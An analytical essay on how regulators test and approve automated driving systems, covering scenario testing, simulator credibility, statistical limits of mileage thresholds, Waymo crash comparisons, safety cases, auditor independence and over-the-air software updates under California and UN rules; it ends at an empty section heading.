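Manufacturers can't rely on meeting every dangerous situation by chance, so they use scenario-based testing, which means testing the car in situations that engineers choose. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies and 10 earlier surveys of how engineers produce these scenarios. Researchers usually describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a van cuts in front of the car". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario has one value from each range, so engineers can run it.

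The scenarios come from experts, crash records and recordings of everyday driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) recommends including common situations as well as hard ones, because hard cases alone don't show how the car performs across its operational design domain (ODD). The paper also describes a European project that lets users search several scenario databases from one place, since each database tends to cover only one country or region. Language models can now write scenarios too, but Zhou and colleagues warn that some may be physically impossible, such as one in which a car turns more sharply than any car can.

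The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly with the number of variables. If a cut-in has six variables and engineers try ten values of each, they need a million tests. At one minute per test, track testing would take almost two years without a break. A thousand simulators running at normal speed would finish in about 17 hours. Engineers can also program a simulator to search for failures instead of running every test.

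Coverage, the share of relevant situations that the tests include, is difficult to measure because somebody first has to list those situations. A manufacturer could test every combination of rain, light and lane width in its database without testing a work zone where the wind has blown the cones over. The earlier reviews that Zhou and colleagues examined all criticized the lack of a standard measure of scenario quality. An international framework for this kind of testing exists, but according to ASN's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it applies to limited-access highways, so it offers little help in testing robotaxis on city streets.

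Someone must then decide what counts as a pass. Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that some legal requirements, such as a minimum following distance, give a clear pass or fail in each test. Others are general, such as the rule in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, that the system must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. The manufacturer has to argue which collisions those are. A few requirements are even less definite, such as the one that the system "shall aim" to keep the car stable in its lane. For these, the authority reads the manufacturer's account and makes spot checks.

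Whether a collision was preventable depends on the imaginary driver with whom the authority compares the car. Suppose a van cuts in and the car is closing on it at 8 metres per second. A driver who takes *r* seconds to react and then brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs a gap of

8*r* + 8²/(2*a*)

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the driver needs 12.6 metres to stop. If the van leaves 15 metres and the car hits it, the car fails the test because the driver could have stopped. But if the authority assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver needs 16.6 metres, so the same crash counts as unavoidable and the car passes. Because changing the assumed reaction time by half a second can change the result, the authority should publish that assumption along with the pass mark.

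Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt to base such assumptions on evidence. Expert assessors judge how well people drive, and researchers turn those judgments into acceptable ranges. So far the researchers have tried this only for keeping a distance on highways.

### The UN's multi-pillar method

The United Nations forum on vehicle regulations combines these tests in what it calls a multi-pillar method. Three of the pillars are virtual, track and real-world testing. The fourth is an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, testing tools and safety management, and the fifth is monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

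In June 2026 the forum adopted two texts that use this approach, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and the draft UN Regulation No. 185. Neither was binding everywhere by December. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation 185 on July 30 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do, and it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The global regulation needs national legislation, and Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that Canada, for example, would have to write its own rules to implement it.

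Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its automated driving system (ADS) is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer's test environments must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). But neither text contains a long list of tests with pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service.

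The authority's own tests mainly check the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) sets out how an assessor might choose these tests, based on the ADS, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. The assessor may pick scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and may run them virtually. Tests at the boundary seem especially worthwhile because they show whether the car detects that it is leaving the conditions in which it may drive.

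Manufacturers would design their cars to pass a fixed list of tests, and the list would soon be out of date. Without one, however, two authorities could disagree about the same evidence. Since countries that apply a UN regulation accept each other's approvals, a manufacturer could take its car to the more lenient authority. A guidance document might narrow the differences, but it was still a draft in September 2026, and the forum expected to vote on it in March 2027.

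### Can the simulator be believed?

A simulated test is useful only if the real car would have done roughly the same thing. The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles lists five things to examine about a simulator: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose.

The basic check of a simulator is to run the same test in it and on a track. Suppose a real car stops for a dummy pedestrian 30 times, and each time the simulated car stops within half a metre of where the real one did. If the simulated car then stops 0.3 metres from a pedestrian in a new scenario, the real car might have hit the pedestrian, so the manufacturer should count a stop as a pass only if it leaves more than half a metre.

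A simulation that matches real tests of braking doesn't show that it would match them on anything else. Op den Camp and de Gelder would require separate validation of the models of the vehicle, the sensors, the surroundings and the people. Brakes follow well-understood physics, but it is harder to simulate what a camera sees when low sun shines on wet asphalt, and harder still to simulate a cyclist who hesitates and then goes.

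A simulator that works in dry weather may not work in fog. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) summarises a proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulator. An auditor could then check whether each simulated test falls within that scope. For example, if a manufacturer validated its simulator only at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, its simulated freeway tests would prove little.

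Officials haven't settled how much error is acceptable. At a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing, the matters still needing agreement included uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

An authority can test a simulator's accuracy without waiting for that agreement. It could choose 20 new track tests, ask the manufacturer for the simulator's prediction of each result, and only then run the tests. This would prevent the manufacturer from adjusting the simulator to match results it already knew.

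Simulation is most valuable when engineers combine it with data on how often each scenario occurs. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that the risk from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by the chance of a crash and the severity of that crash, and that the total risk is the sum across all scenarios. If another car cuts in closely once every 500 miles, and the simulated car crashes in one of every 10,000 cut-ins, the real car should crash this way once every 5 million miles. But if the simulator makes crashes look five times rarer than they are, the true figure is once every million miles, and engineers could not detect the error from the calculation.

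### What a clean record proves

Road testing avoids the errors of a simulator, but measuring the rate of rare events this way takes a very long time. Suppose crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a crash-free record would be less than 5 percent likely, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

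For California's 50,000 miles, the bound is one crash per 16,700 miles. American drivers average about 13,500 miles a year, so a crash-free test rules out only cars that would crash more than about once every 15 months of ordinary driving. A car that crashed once every 50,000 miles would still have a 37 percent chance of finishing the test without a crash.

If the car crashes during the test, the bound gets worse. The 3 becomes about 4.7 after one crash and 6.3 after two, so a car with two crashes in 50,000 miles might crash as often as once every 7,900 miles.

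Comparing death rates takes far more driving. About 1.2 people die on United States roads for every 100 million miles driven. To rule out a rate that high, a fleet must drive about 250 million miles without a death, which is 5,000 times California's threshold. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the same calculation in 2016 with a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

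Companies testing in California together drove a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Even if a single system had driven all those miles without a death, that would rule out only death rates more than 28 times that of human drivers.

The formula also holds only if the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive in service and the manufacturer does not change the software during testing. A company that does most of its testing on quiet Sunday mornings will get a low crash rate that doesn't apply to Friday evenings.

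### Counting encounters instead of miles

Miles are the wrong unit for many permit conditions. To judge whether a car handles construction zones, an authority needs to know how many the car has driven through, because miles without one provide no evidence.

If a car fails in a share *p* of the construction zones it meets, its chance of getting through *n* zones without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, the car must get through about 3,000 zones in a row without a failure. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each met five zones a day would average five failures a day.

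The next table shows what 50,000 clean miles would prove about three kinds of encounter. The frequencies are invented, and the real ones vary by city.

| Encounter | How often | Encounters in 50,000 miles | Failure rate excluded | Miles to exclude one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | Every 100 miles | 500 | Above 1 in 170 | 300,000 |
| Emergency vehicle with its siren on | Every 500 miles | 100 | Above 1 in 34 | 1.5 million |
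| School bus with its red lights flashing | Every 5,000 miles | 10 | Above 1 in 4 | 15 million |

A car that drives past one in five stopped school buses could still pass the 50,000-mile test. It would have roughly a one in nine chance of encountering ten stopped buses without making a mistake.

Tracks and simulators can help here, because engineers can use them to stage 100 school-bus stops in a few days. But 3,000 trips through the same construction zone may show only that the car can handle that zone. The authority therefore needs to know how many different layouts the car drove through, and in what weather and light, as well as the total number of trips.

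### What California's mileage thresholds are for

The number of test miles California requires depends on the type of vehicle. A low-speed vehicle is one that can't exceed 25 miles per hour, and a heavy vehicle is one that weighs at least 10,001 pounds when fully loaded. The table shows how many miles the California DMV requires before a first permit and before an amendment, and the crash rate that driving those miles without a crash would rule out.

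| Vehicle | Miles before the first driverless deployment permit | Rate excluded | Miles before an amendment | Rate excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed | 10,000 | Above 1 per 3,300 miles | 10,000 | Above 1 per 3,300 miles |
| Light | 50,000 at each testing stage | Above 1 per 16,700 miles, per stage | 25,000 | Above 1 per 8,300 miles |
| Heavy | 500,000 with a driver, then 500,000 without | Above 1 per 167,000 miles, per stage | 250,000 | Above 1 per 83,000 miles |

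Heavy vehicles may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles at each stage in other states, if the manufacturer gives California the same reports on those miles. For an amendment, they may drive up to 200,000 of the 250,000 miles elsewhere. Asking more of trucks makes sense because a loaded truck does much more damage in a crash.

None of these distances can show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver, but the testing can reveal frequent failures before the vehicle carries paying passengers. The company also has to practise with its remote staff, and it can check its simulator against real drives. An official can then examine how the company investigated and fixed each failure.

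Raising the mileage threshold enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers would not work. At the recent pace of testing in California, all the companies together would need almost 28 years to drive 250 million miles. If the cars were safer than human drivers, the delay would lead to more deaths.

To amend a permit for a light vehicle, a company needs only 25,000 test miles, half as many as for the first permit, although freeways may be a bigger change for the software than anything it handled at the start. The miles must cover the "intended operational design domain", which includes all the streets the company already uses, and the rule doesn't set a minimum for the new part. A company adding freeways could therefore drive much of the required distance on familiar streets.

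The DMV can fix this without a new regulation, because it is allowed to request any further information it needs to assess safety. When a company applies to add freeways, the DMV could ask how many miles its cars drove on freeways and how many merges, construction zones and police stops they encountered there.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Once a company runs a large service, its record becomes long enough to compare with that of human drivers. Waymo has by far the most driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) examined 56.7 million of them, driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo paid for it and employed the researchers.

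In a comparison of Waymo's crashes with police records of human crashes on surface streets in the same areas, Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or death was 85 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 99 percent. For injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96 percent, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few such crashes, but even a 39 percent reduction would be a large improvement.

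The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have an even chance of causing none. For this reason, Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has repeatedly warned against claims that robotaxis save lives.

Critics have also attacked the human crash figures used for comparison. Companies must report even minor crashes, while people often don't call the police, so the human figures are too low. Waymo's researchers raise the human injury figures to allow for this, so critics can object that the result depends on their estimate. Their best reply is that Waymo also has fewer crashes that deploy an airbag, which people seldom leave unreported. A busy city centre also has more crashes per mile than a suburb, so the researchers give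 more weight to human crashes in the areas where Waymo drives most.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones, and old cars without automatic braking. A study of liability claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with people driving recent models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injuries. But Waymo took part in that study too, and the drivers of recent models could still include drunk drivers.

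An average driver is a reasonable benchmark for predicting how many injuries a city would avoid if robotaxis replaced ordinary cars, but the UN texts require the system to match a *competent and careful* driver, who has fewer crashes than average. Beating the average by 85 percent may well be enough to meet that standard, but nobody has crash statistics for careful drivers alone.

According to the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes to federal regulators in 12 months, and 218 crashes with injuries since 2021. Nobody can tell whether those counts are high or low without the number of miles driven and a comparable figure for human drivers.

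### Why a low average is not enough

Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. But in the same period, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another reportedly ignored a police vehicle that was slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred the company from freeways until it could show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely.

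Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its crash rate therefore doesn't include them. It also leaves out other possible breaches of legal conditions that cause no crash, such as an illegal U-turn on an empty street, a trip outside the permitted hours, or a car blocking a fire engine.

An average can also hide danger in particular conditions. Suppose that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles everywhere, and that a driverless fleet has 0.5 on ordinary roads and 20 in construction zones, where it drives 1 percent of its miles. The fleet's overall rate is about 0.7, 83 percent lower than the human rate, but its rate in construction zones, where people work in the road, is five times the human rate.

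Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding found signs of such unevenness in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). They compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driving automation with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their estimated odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn and dusk and twice as high when turning. The data mixed driverless cars with driver-assistance systems and covered only crashes, not the miles driven in each condition. The result is therefore a reason to look more closely at those conditions, but it doesn't measure Waymo's risk in them.

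The DMV could not have foreseen the problem on Route 101 from the study of 56.7 million miles either, because the study's benchmark covered only surface streets. Evidence for letting the cars back onto freeways has to come from freeways. It should include how many construction zones and emergency vehicles the cars met there, how varied these were, and how many times a car did the wrong thing.

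## What does a safety case add, and who can audit it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer could give an authority the results of thousands of tests without explaining why they show that its cars will drive safely on streets where they haven't been tested. A safety case has to include that explanation. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

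A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the manufacturer wants the authority to accept. The evidence is test results, records and analyses, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The assumptions must also be true for the argument to work, but the safety case doesn't prove them.

### A safety case for closed lanes

Take the claim "the vehicle does not enter closed lanes". No amount of testing could prove that this will never happen, so a careful manufacturer would claim a rate instead. It might claim that its cars enter no more than one in 10,000 of the closed lanes they encounter. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

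The argument is that the car has two defences. It downloads a list that contains 90 percent of closures and never enters a closure on it. Its cameras also detect cones and barriers, and miss only one closure in 1,000. The car therefore enters a closed lane only if the closure is missing from the list and the cameras miss it too. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What an auditor would ask |
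|---|---|---|---|
| The list contains 90 percent of closures | Staff drove around the city and compared the closures they found with the list | The staff's routes resemble the cars' routes | Did the staff also look at night and on freeways? |
| The car never enters a listed closure | Real and simulated trips past listed closures | The car has the latest list | What happens if a crew closes a second lane an hour early? |
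| The cameras miss one closure in 1,000 | 3,000 closures in a row without a miss | The test closures resemble real ones | Who laid out the cones? |
| Remote assistants never send a car into a closure | Training files and logs of past requests | An assistant can see the whole closure on the screen | How often has an assistant made this mistake? |

An auditor should notice that the calculation leaves out the remote assistants. But its worst weakness is the multiplication, which is valid only if the cameras work as well on unlisted closures as on listed ones. Crews are more likely to leave a closure off the list when the job is short and improvised, and such a job may be marked by only four cones and a parked truck. If the cameras miss one in 50 unlisted closures, the car enters one closed lane in 500, which is 20 times the claimed rate, even if every test result in the safety case is genuine.

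To fix this, the manufacturer's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 *unlisted* closures without missing one. On public roads, they would have to encounter 30,000 closures in total to find that many. Engineers could stage unlisted closures on a track much sooner, but the auditor would then have to judge whether they resemble real ones.

The auditor should also question how the safety case defines "closed". A police officer can close a lane by standing in it with a raised hand, and a safety case that counts only lanes with cones would not cover that.

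A safety case should also cover failures. Suppose a company claims that its cars enter only one in 10,000 of the closed construction zones they encounter. The three Waymo cars that drove into a closed zone on Route 101 would be evidence against such a claim, but its strength would depend on how the company counts them. If the fleet had encountered 1,000 closures, the chance of at least three independent entries at the claimed rate would be about one in 6,500. The company could reply that three cars with the same software made one mistake in one place. The chance of at least one entry would be about 10 percent, so counting the three as one would leave only weak evidence against the claim. The safety case should therefore set the counting rule before any failure occurs.

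### What California asks for

California's April 2026 rules require a manufacturer to submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case when it applies for a deployment permit. The California DMV defines a safety case as an argument that provides a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the automated driving system (ADS) does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV must reach the same conclusion before it grants the permit, so the manufacturer in effect supplies the reasoning for the DMV's decision.

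The description must cover evidence in five areas. The regulation's list of definitions includes only cybersecurity, but the other four have fairly settled meanings in engineering. Each area covers a different way a car could end up in a closed lane.

| Area | What it deals with | How it could put a car in a closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | Faults in hardware or software | A camera fails, and the car carries on as if it could still see |
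| Safety of the intended function | Designs that can't cope even when every part works | Low sun hides the cones from a working camera |
| AI safety | Risks particular to machine learning | The software learned from pictures of orange cones and doesn't recognise green ones |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on the vehicle, or on the communications and remote assistance that support it | An attacker deletes a closure from the list |
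| Operational safety | Mistakes in running the fleet | Nobody updates the list over a holiday weekend |

Engineers usually use ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO 21448 for the safety of the intended function. The categories overlap, since a failure to recognise a green cone could also count as a design weakness. The California DMV listed AI safety separately because industry frameworks increasingly do the same, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026).

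The manufacturer must also provide "core safety information", which has 14 elements. The first is the use case, which may include the expected fleet size and the likely hazards. Others cover the operational design domain (ODD), system design, changes to the base vehicle, testing, controls and displays, safety management, maintenance and remote operations. The rest cover incident response, the aftermath of a crash, first responders, cybersecurity and misuse by passengers. According to the California DMV, a manufacturer must justify leaving out any element it considers inapplicable.

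The wording of the list matters to an auditor. For remote operations and incident response, the description "shall include" certain details, such as how the company rehearses its response. For testing, it only "may include" how the tests cover known and undiscovered dangerous situations. This coverage is probably the most important issue in the document, but an applicant could try to address it in one sentence. The design element is also weak, because it requires only "non-proprietary" aspects. If the manufacturer treats the interaction between its cameras and map as proprietary, the description may omit it, even though the closed-lane argument depends on it.

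### The industry's objections and the DMV's answers

The DMV published its first draft in April 2025 and revised it twice after receiving comments. Some companies welcomed the safety case. The self-driving truck developer Plus told the DMV that safety case documentation was a more meaningful sign of readiness than mileage. Most of the argument was about how much a manufacturer should have to hand over, and the DMV conceded several points.

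An early draft required a "completed" safety case in "compliance with" the five areas. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the agency agreed to remove both phrases after commenters objected. The DMV accepted that a manufacturer keeps refining its safety case for as long as the system is in use, and that no single standard covers the safety of an ADS. Applicants may therefore choose their own standards, but they must state which ones they used, and an auditor can still object to a poor choice.

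The DMV also made a larger concession by agreeing that manufacturers need only describe how their evidence supports the safety case, because the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". In the closed-lane example, a manufacturer might report 3,000 closures without a miss, and only the test files would show that engineers had laid out 2,900 of them on the same track. The DMV can still ask for those files, and it would be sensible to demand all the evidence behind a few important claims in each application.

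The DMV dropped a third requirement, that manufacturers submit an updated safety case within 10 business days of a material change. Commenters said it was unclear which changes were "material". The DMV will now see a new description only when the manufacturer makes another application or the DMV asks for one, so the version in its files may be out of date. The DMV could have defined "material" instead, for example as any change that makes a stated assumption false.

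According to Inside Global Tech, however, the DMV rejected some commenters' complaint that the requirement went further than accepted industry definitions, including the one in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Its answer is persuasive because it took the 14 elements from the best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which is itself an industry group. The record of the looser federal approach also supports the DMV. For almost a decade, NHTSA has invited manufacturers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on, and companies have mostly submitted general descriptions of their products.

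In comments on the December 2025 draft, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) complained that nobody had published criteria for choosing outside experts. The California DMV defended its right to use them by citing a state law that encourages it to consult specialists in automotive safety, and argued that judging compliance takes the same expertise as writing the rules. The final text on deployment permits still says only that the review "may involve consultation with third-party experts". SVLG's objection was fair. A short public rule on qualifications and conflicts of interest would protect a manufacturer from a reviewer who works for a rival, and the public from one who hopes to work for the manufacturer.

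### Process, argument and vehicle

An auditor can examine how the company works, whether its safety argument is sound, or how the car drives. A company can pass one of these audits and fail another.

A process audit examines the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its routines for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the remedy worked. In the closed-lane example, the auditor might pick ten times a car entered a closed lane and trace each from the first report to the software fix. If the company failed to investigate four of them, it has a problem even if its cars have a good record. But a company can investigate every failure promptly and still have cars that fail too often.

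Someone auditing the argument would find the faulty multiplication, and might need only the safety case, a calculator and some knowledge of how road crews work. Retesting the vehicle means putting out four cones and a truck, without telling the manufacturer where, and seeing what the car does. Retesting is the only one of the three checks that doesn't rely on the manufacturer's account of its car. A few retests can expose a common failure but can't rule out a rare one.

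European and UN rules use all three. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that the manufacturer first uses the safety case to decide whether its system is ready for assessment, then submits the safety case to the authority. For each specific legal requirement, they want the safety case to include a table of every test and its result and to explain how the manufacturer chose the tests. That explanation would have revealed the 2,900 closures on one track.

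Regulators in other fields publish "acceptable means of compliance", optional methods they have already agreed to accept. A manufacturer may use a different method if it shows the result is equally safe. This approach could make judgments about safety cases more consistent. It could also suit California, which wants to avoid imposing a single standard but has few examples to show applicants what is good enough.

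UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, requires separate assessments of a company's processes and its vehicles. The authority first audits the company's cybersecurity management and issues a certificate valid for up to three years, which the company needs to get a vehicle type approved. The authority therefore does not have to examine the same company again for every model. The certificate covers the company's methods and does not show that a particular car is secure.

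UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, lists subjects that a safety case must address and common mistakes that it should avoid. It doesn't prescribe road tests with pass marks or set a minimum level of safety for the car. It requires an independent assessment, but the assessor may work for the manufacturer if the company gives them enough independence. A statement that a company "follows UL 4600" is therefore much less informative than a report by a named outside assessor.

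California requires companies to describe their safety management systems, with examples of incidents they found and dealt with. It also reviews a description of the safety case's argument. When members of the public suggested stricter controls, the DMV relied on the safety case and declined to require its own tests before granting a permit. It relied on the safety case again when it dropped a plan to make trucking companies list every route, and when a company asked for rules on weather forecasting. The safety case therefore has to cover what specific rules or official tests might have covered, although the DMV may see only a description of it.

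### What outside audits have covered

Waymo has hired outside auditors to examine its safety case and its remote assistance. The value of such an audit to the public depends on which standard the auditor applied, who chose the records the auditor saw, what the auditor found wrong, and whether the company publishes the auditor's report or only its own summary. An audit of remote assistance could confirm that every assistant had the right training and still not show how long cars would wait for help in a blackout.

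Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, allowed a much deeper investigation, but only after one of its cars struck a woman in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car had knocked her into the Cruise car's path, and the Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Exponent found that the car had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

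Cruise published the findings in January 2024. They were highly critical of its managers even though Cruise paid for the investigation, so a paid investigator can be frank. But Cruise had already lost its California permits and needed to regain regulators' trust, which gave it a strong reason to open its files. A company seeking good publicity for a successful service has much less reason to do so. The investigation also covered one crash and its aftermath and did not assess whether the whole fleet was safe.

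### Who should pay the auditor?

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may hesitate to report problems for fear of losing a customer. The best evidence comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher.

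The researchers randomly chose half of the plants, assigned their auditors by lottery, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their emissions, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

Honest experts might disagree about a safety argument, so checking one is harder than repeating a smoke measurement, which a second team can do in an afternoon. Much of the method would still transfer to driverless cars. The DMV could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each application and pay them from a fund that manufacturers finance. A second auditor could repeat part of the review in a few randomly chosen cases. California's current rule partly does this, because the outside experts work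 under contract to the DMV, but it doesn't require the DMV to use them.

Without such help, the DMV's staff would need to understand machine learning, brake hardware, cybersecurity and human attention well enough to challenge the people who built the system. Defenders of safety cases reply that regulators need this expertise under any method, and that a clear argument helps them see where to look. That is true of a good safety case, but a long, poorly organised one can make an important assumption hard to find, and an authority should be willing to send it back for that reason alone.

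### Does writing a safety case make a company overconfident?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may explain away signs that it isn't. She would rather engineers start from the ways the system could cause harm. She also pointed out that there was little careful research on whether safety cases make systems safer.

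The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft strongly supports her argument. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The people involved had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE had left more than 40 percent of the hazards it listed "open", and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

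A robotaxi company whose cars have driven millions of miles could easily make the same assumption. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind the people writing them to look for risks.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to justify confidence in critical systems, have proposed a more formal remedy. They want safety-case authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and then either refute each one or openly accept the remaining doubt. In the closed-lane example, one defeater would be that the cameras may do worse on unlisted closures. An auditor could add others, and would have reason to be suspicious of a safety case that recorded no serious ones.

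UL 4600 requires companies to keep measuring doubtful assumptions after the cars enter service. The manufacturer in the example assumed its list contained 90 percent of closures. If a later count finds only 70 percent, the calculated rate of entering closed lanes triples even though the car has not changed, and the company has to revise the argument or restrict the cars. California's rules don't expressly require a manufacturer to attach such a measurement to each assumption. The DMV could ask for one in every application, along with the value at which the manufacturer would accept that its claim had failed.

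## Is the system that was tested the one on the road?

A safety case and the tests behind it cover one version of an automated driving system (ADS), which the manufacturer may replace within weeks. Even if the version stays the same, good test results can mislead if the software drives better during tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and lowered the cars' emissions during them.

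### Updates that need no permission

Robotaxi companies send new software to their cars wirelessly, and an over-the-air update can reach a whole fleet overnight. It may correct one street on a map or replace the neural network that recognises pedestrians.

In California, a manufacturer must submit a new application only for the changes listed in section 228.12. The list covers changes to what the permit allows the vehicles to do and does not include software changes.

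| Change | New application? |
|---|---|
| Start driving on freeways | Yes, because this adds a type of road |
| Drive in heavy rain that the permit excludes | Yes, because this removes a restriction |
| Work an extra hour on Sundays | Yes, because this changes the hours |
| Raise the top speed by 10 miles per hour | No, because the threshold is 15 above the permitted speed |
| Replace the software that detects pedestrians | No |
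| Hire a new remote driver | No, but the manufacturer must tell the DMV within 10 business days |

A company with ordinary light vehicles must drive 25,000 test miles before its cars may operate for an extra hour on Sundays, but it does not have to drive any test miles before replacing the software that detects pedestrians.

Letting companies update freely helps them fix faults quickly. The California DMV requires each manufacturer to certify that it will update its ADS "as necessary to improve safety". If every fix needed 25,000 miles and an official's approval, cars with a known fault would either stay on the road for months or stand idle. But a company will describe almost any update as an improvement, and the DMV may not hear about the update.

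The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a manufacturer deploys autonomous functions that its application didn't disclose. But an update that makes a vehicle better or worse at detecting pedestrians hardly adds a new function. The DMV can also act, with 30 days' notice, if a manufacturer fails to report a change to the information in its application within 10 business days. On a strict reading, this reporting duty covers an update that makes the application's description of the safety case untrue. A manufacturer would reply that the DMV considered an explicit duty to update the safety case after a material change, and dropped it. The DMV should say which reading it accepts before it needs to rely on one.

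The DMV learns of some updates because a manufacturer that reports a safety defect to federal regulators must send the DMV a copy of the report the same day.

### Version numbers under the UN rules

Countries that use type approval have rules specifically for software. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) took effect on January 22, 2021. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says its aim is to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with the type approval. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a manufacturer can't get type approval until it passes an audit of how it manages updates. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which version runs on which vehicle type, and whether an update affects the approval.

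The regulation provides for an identifier called an RXSWIN, short for "Regulation X Software Identification Number". The X stands for the regulation concerned, so steering software under Regulation No. 79 has its own identifier. UL Solutions, a certification company, explains that an inspector can read the number from the vehicle and use it to check whether the software is approved.

The manufacturer has to change the number only when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same number may run different code. To find out exactly which software a car should have, an inspector also needs the manufacturer's register of the software versions covered by each number.

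These rules assume that software changes only when somebody updates it. A UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs confirms this for AI in vehicle safety systems, which do not keep learning in service. Retraining produces a new version, which needs new validation and a controlled update. If each car kept learning in service, the cars' software would gradually diverge, and a version number would be of little use for identifying what a car was running.

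The forum has not decided how large a change to an ADS should trigger a new assessment. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the forum's list of remaining work on the new ADS rules included "system updates and thresholds", and that experts were still discussing how to apply the identifier to separate components. How the identifier applies to components will matter for carmakers that buy their ADS from a supplier.

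### What a new version might break

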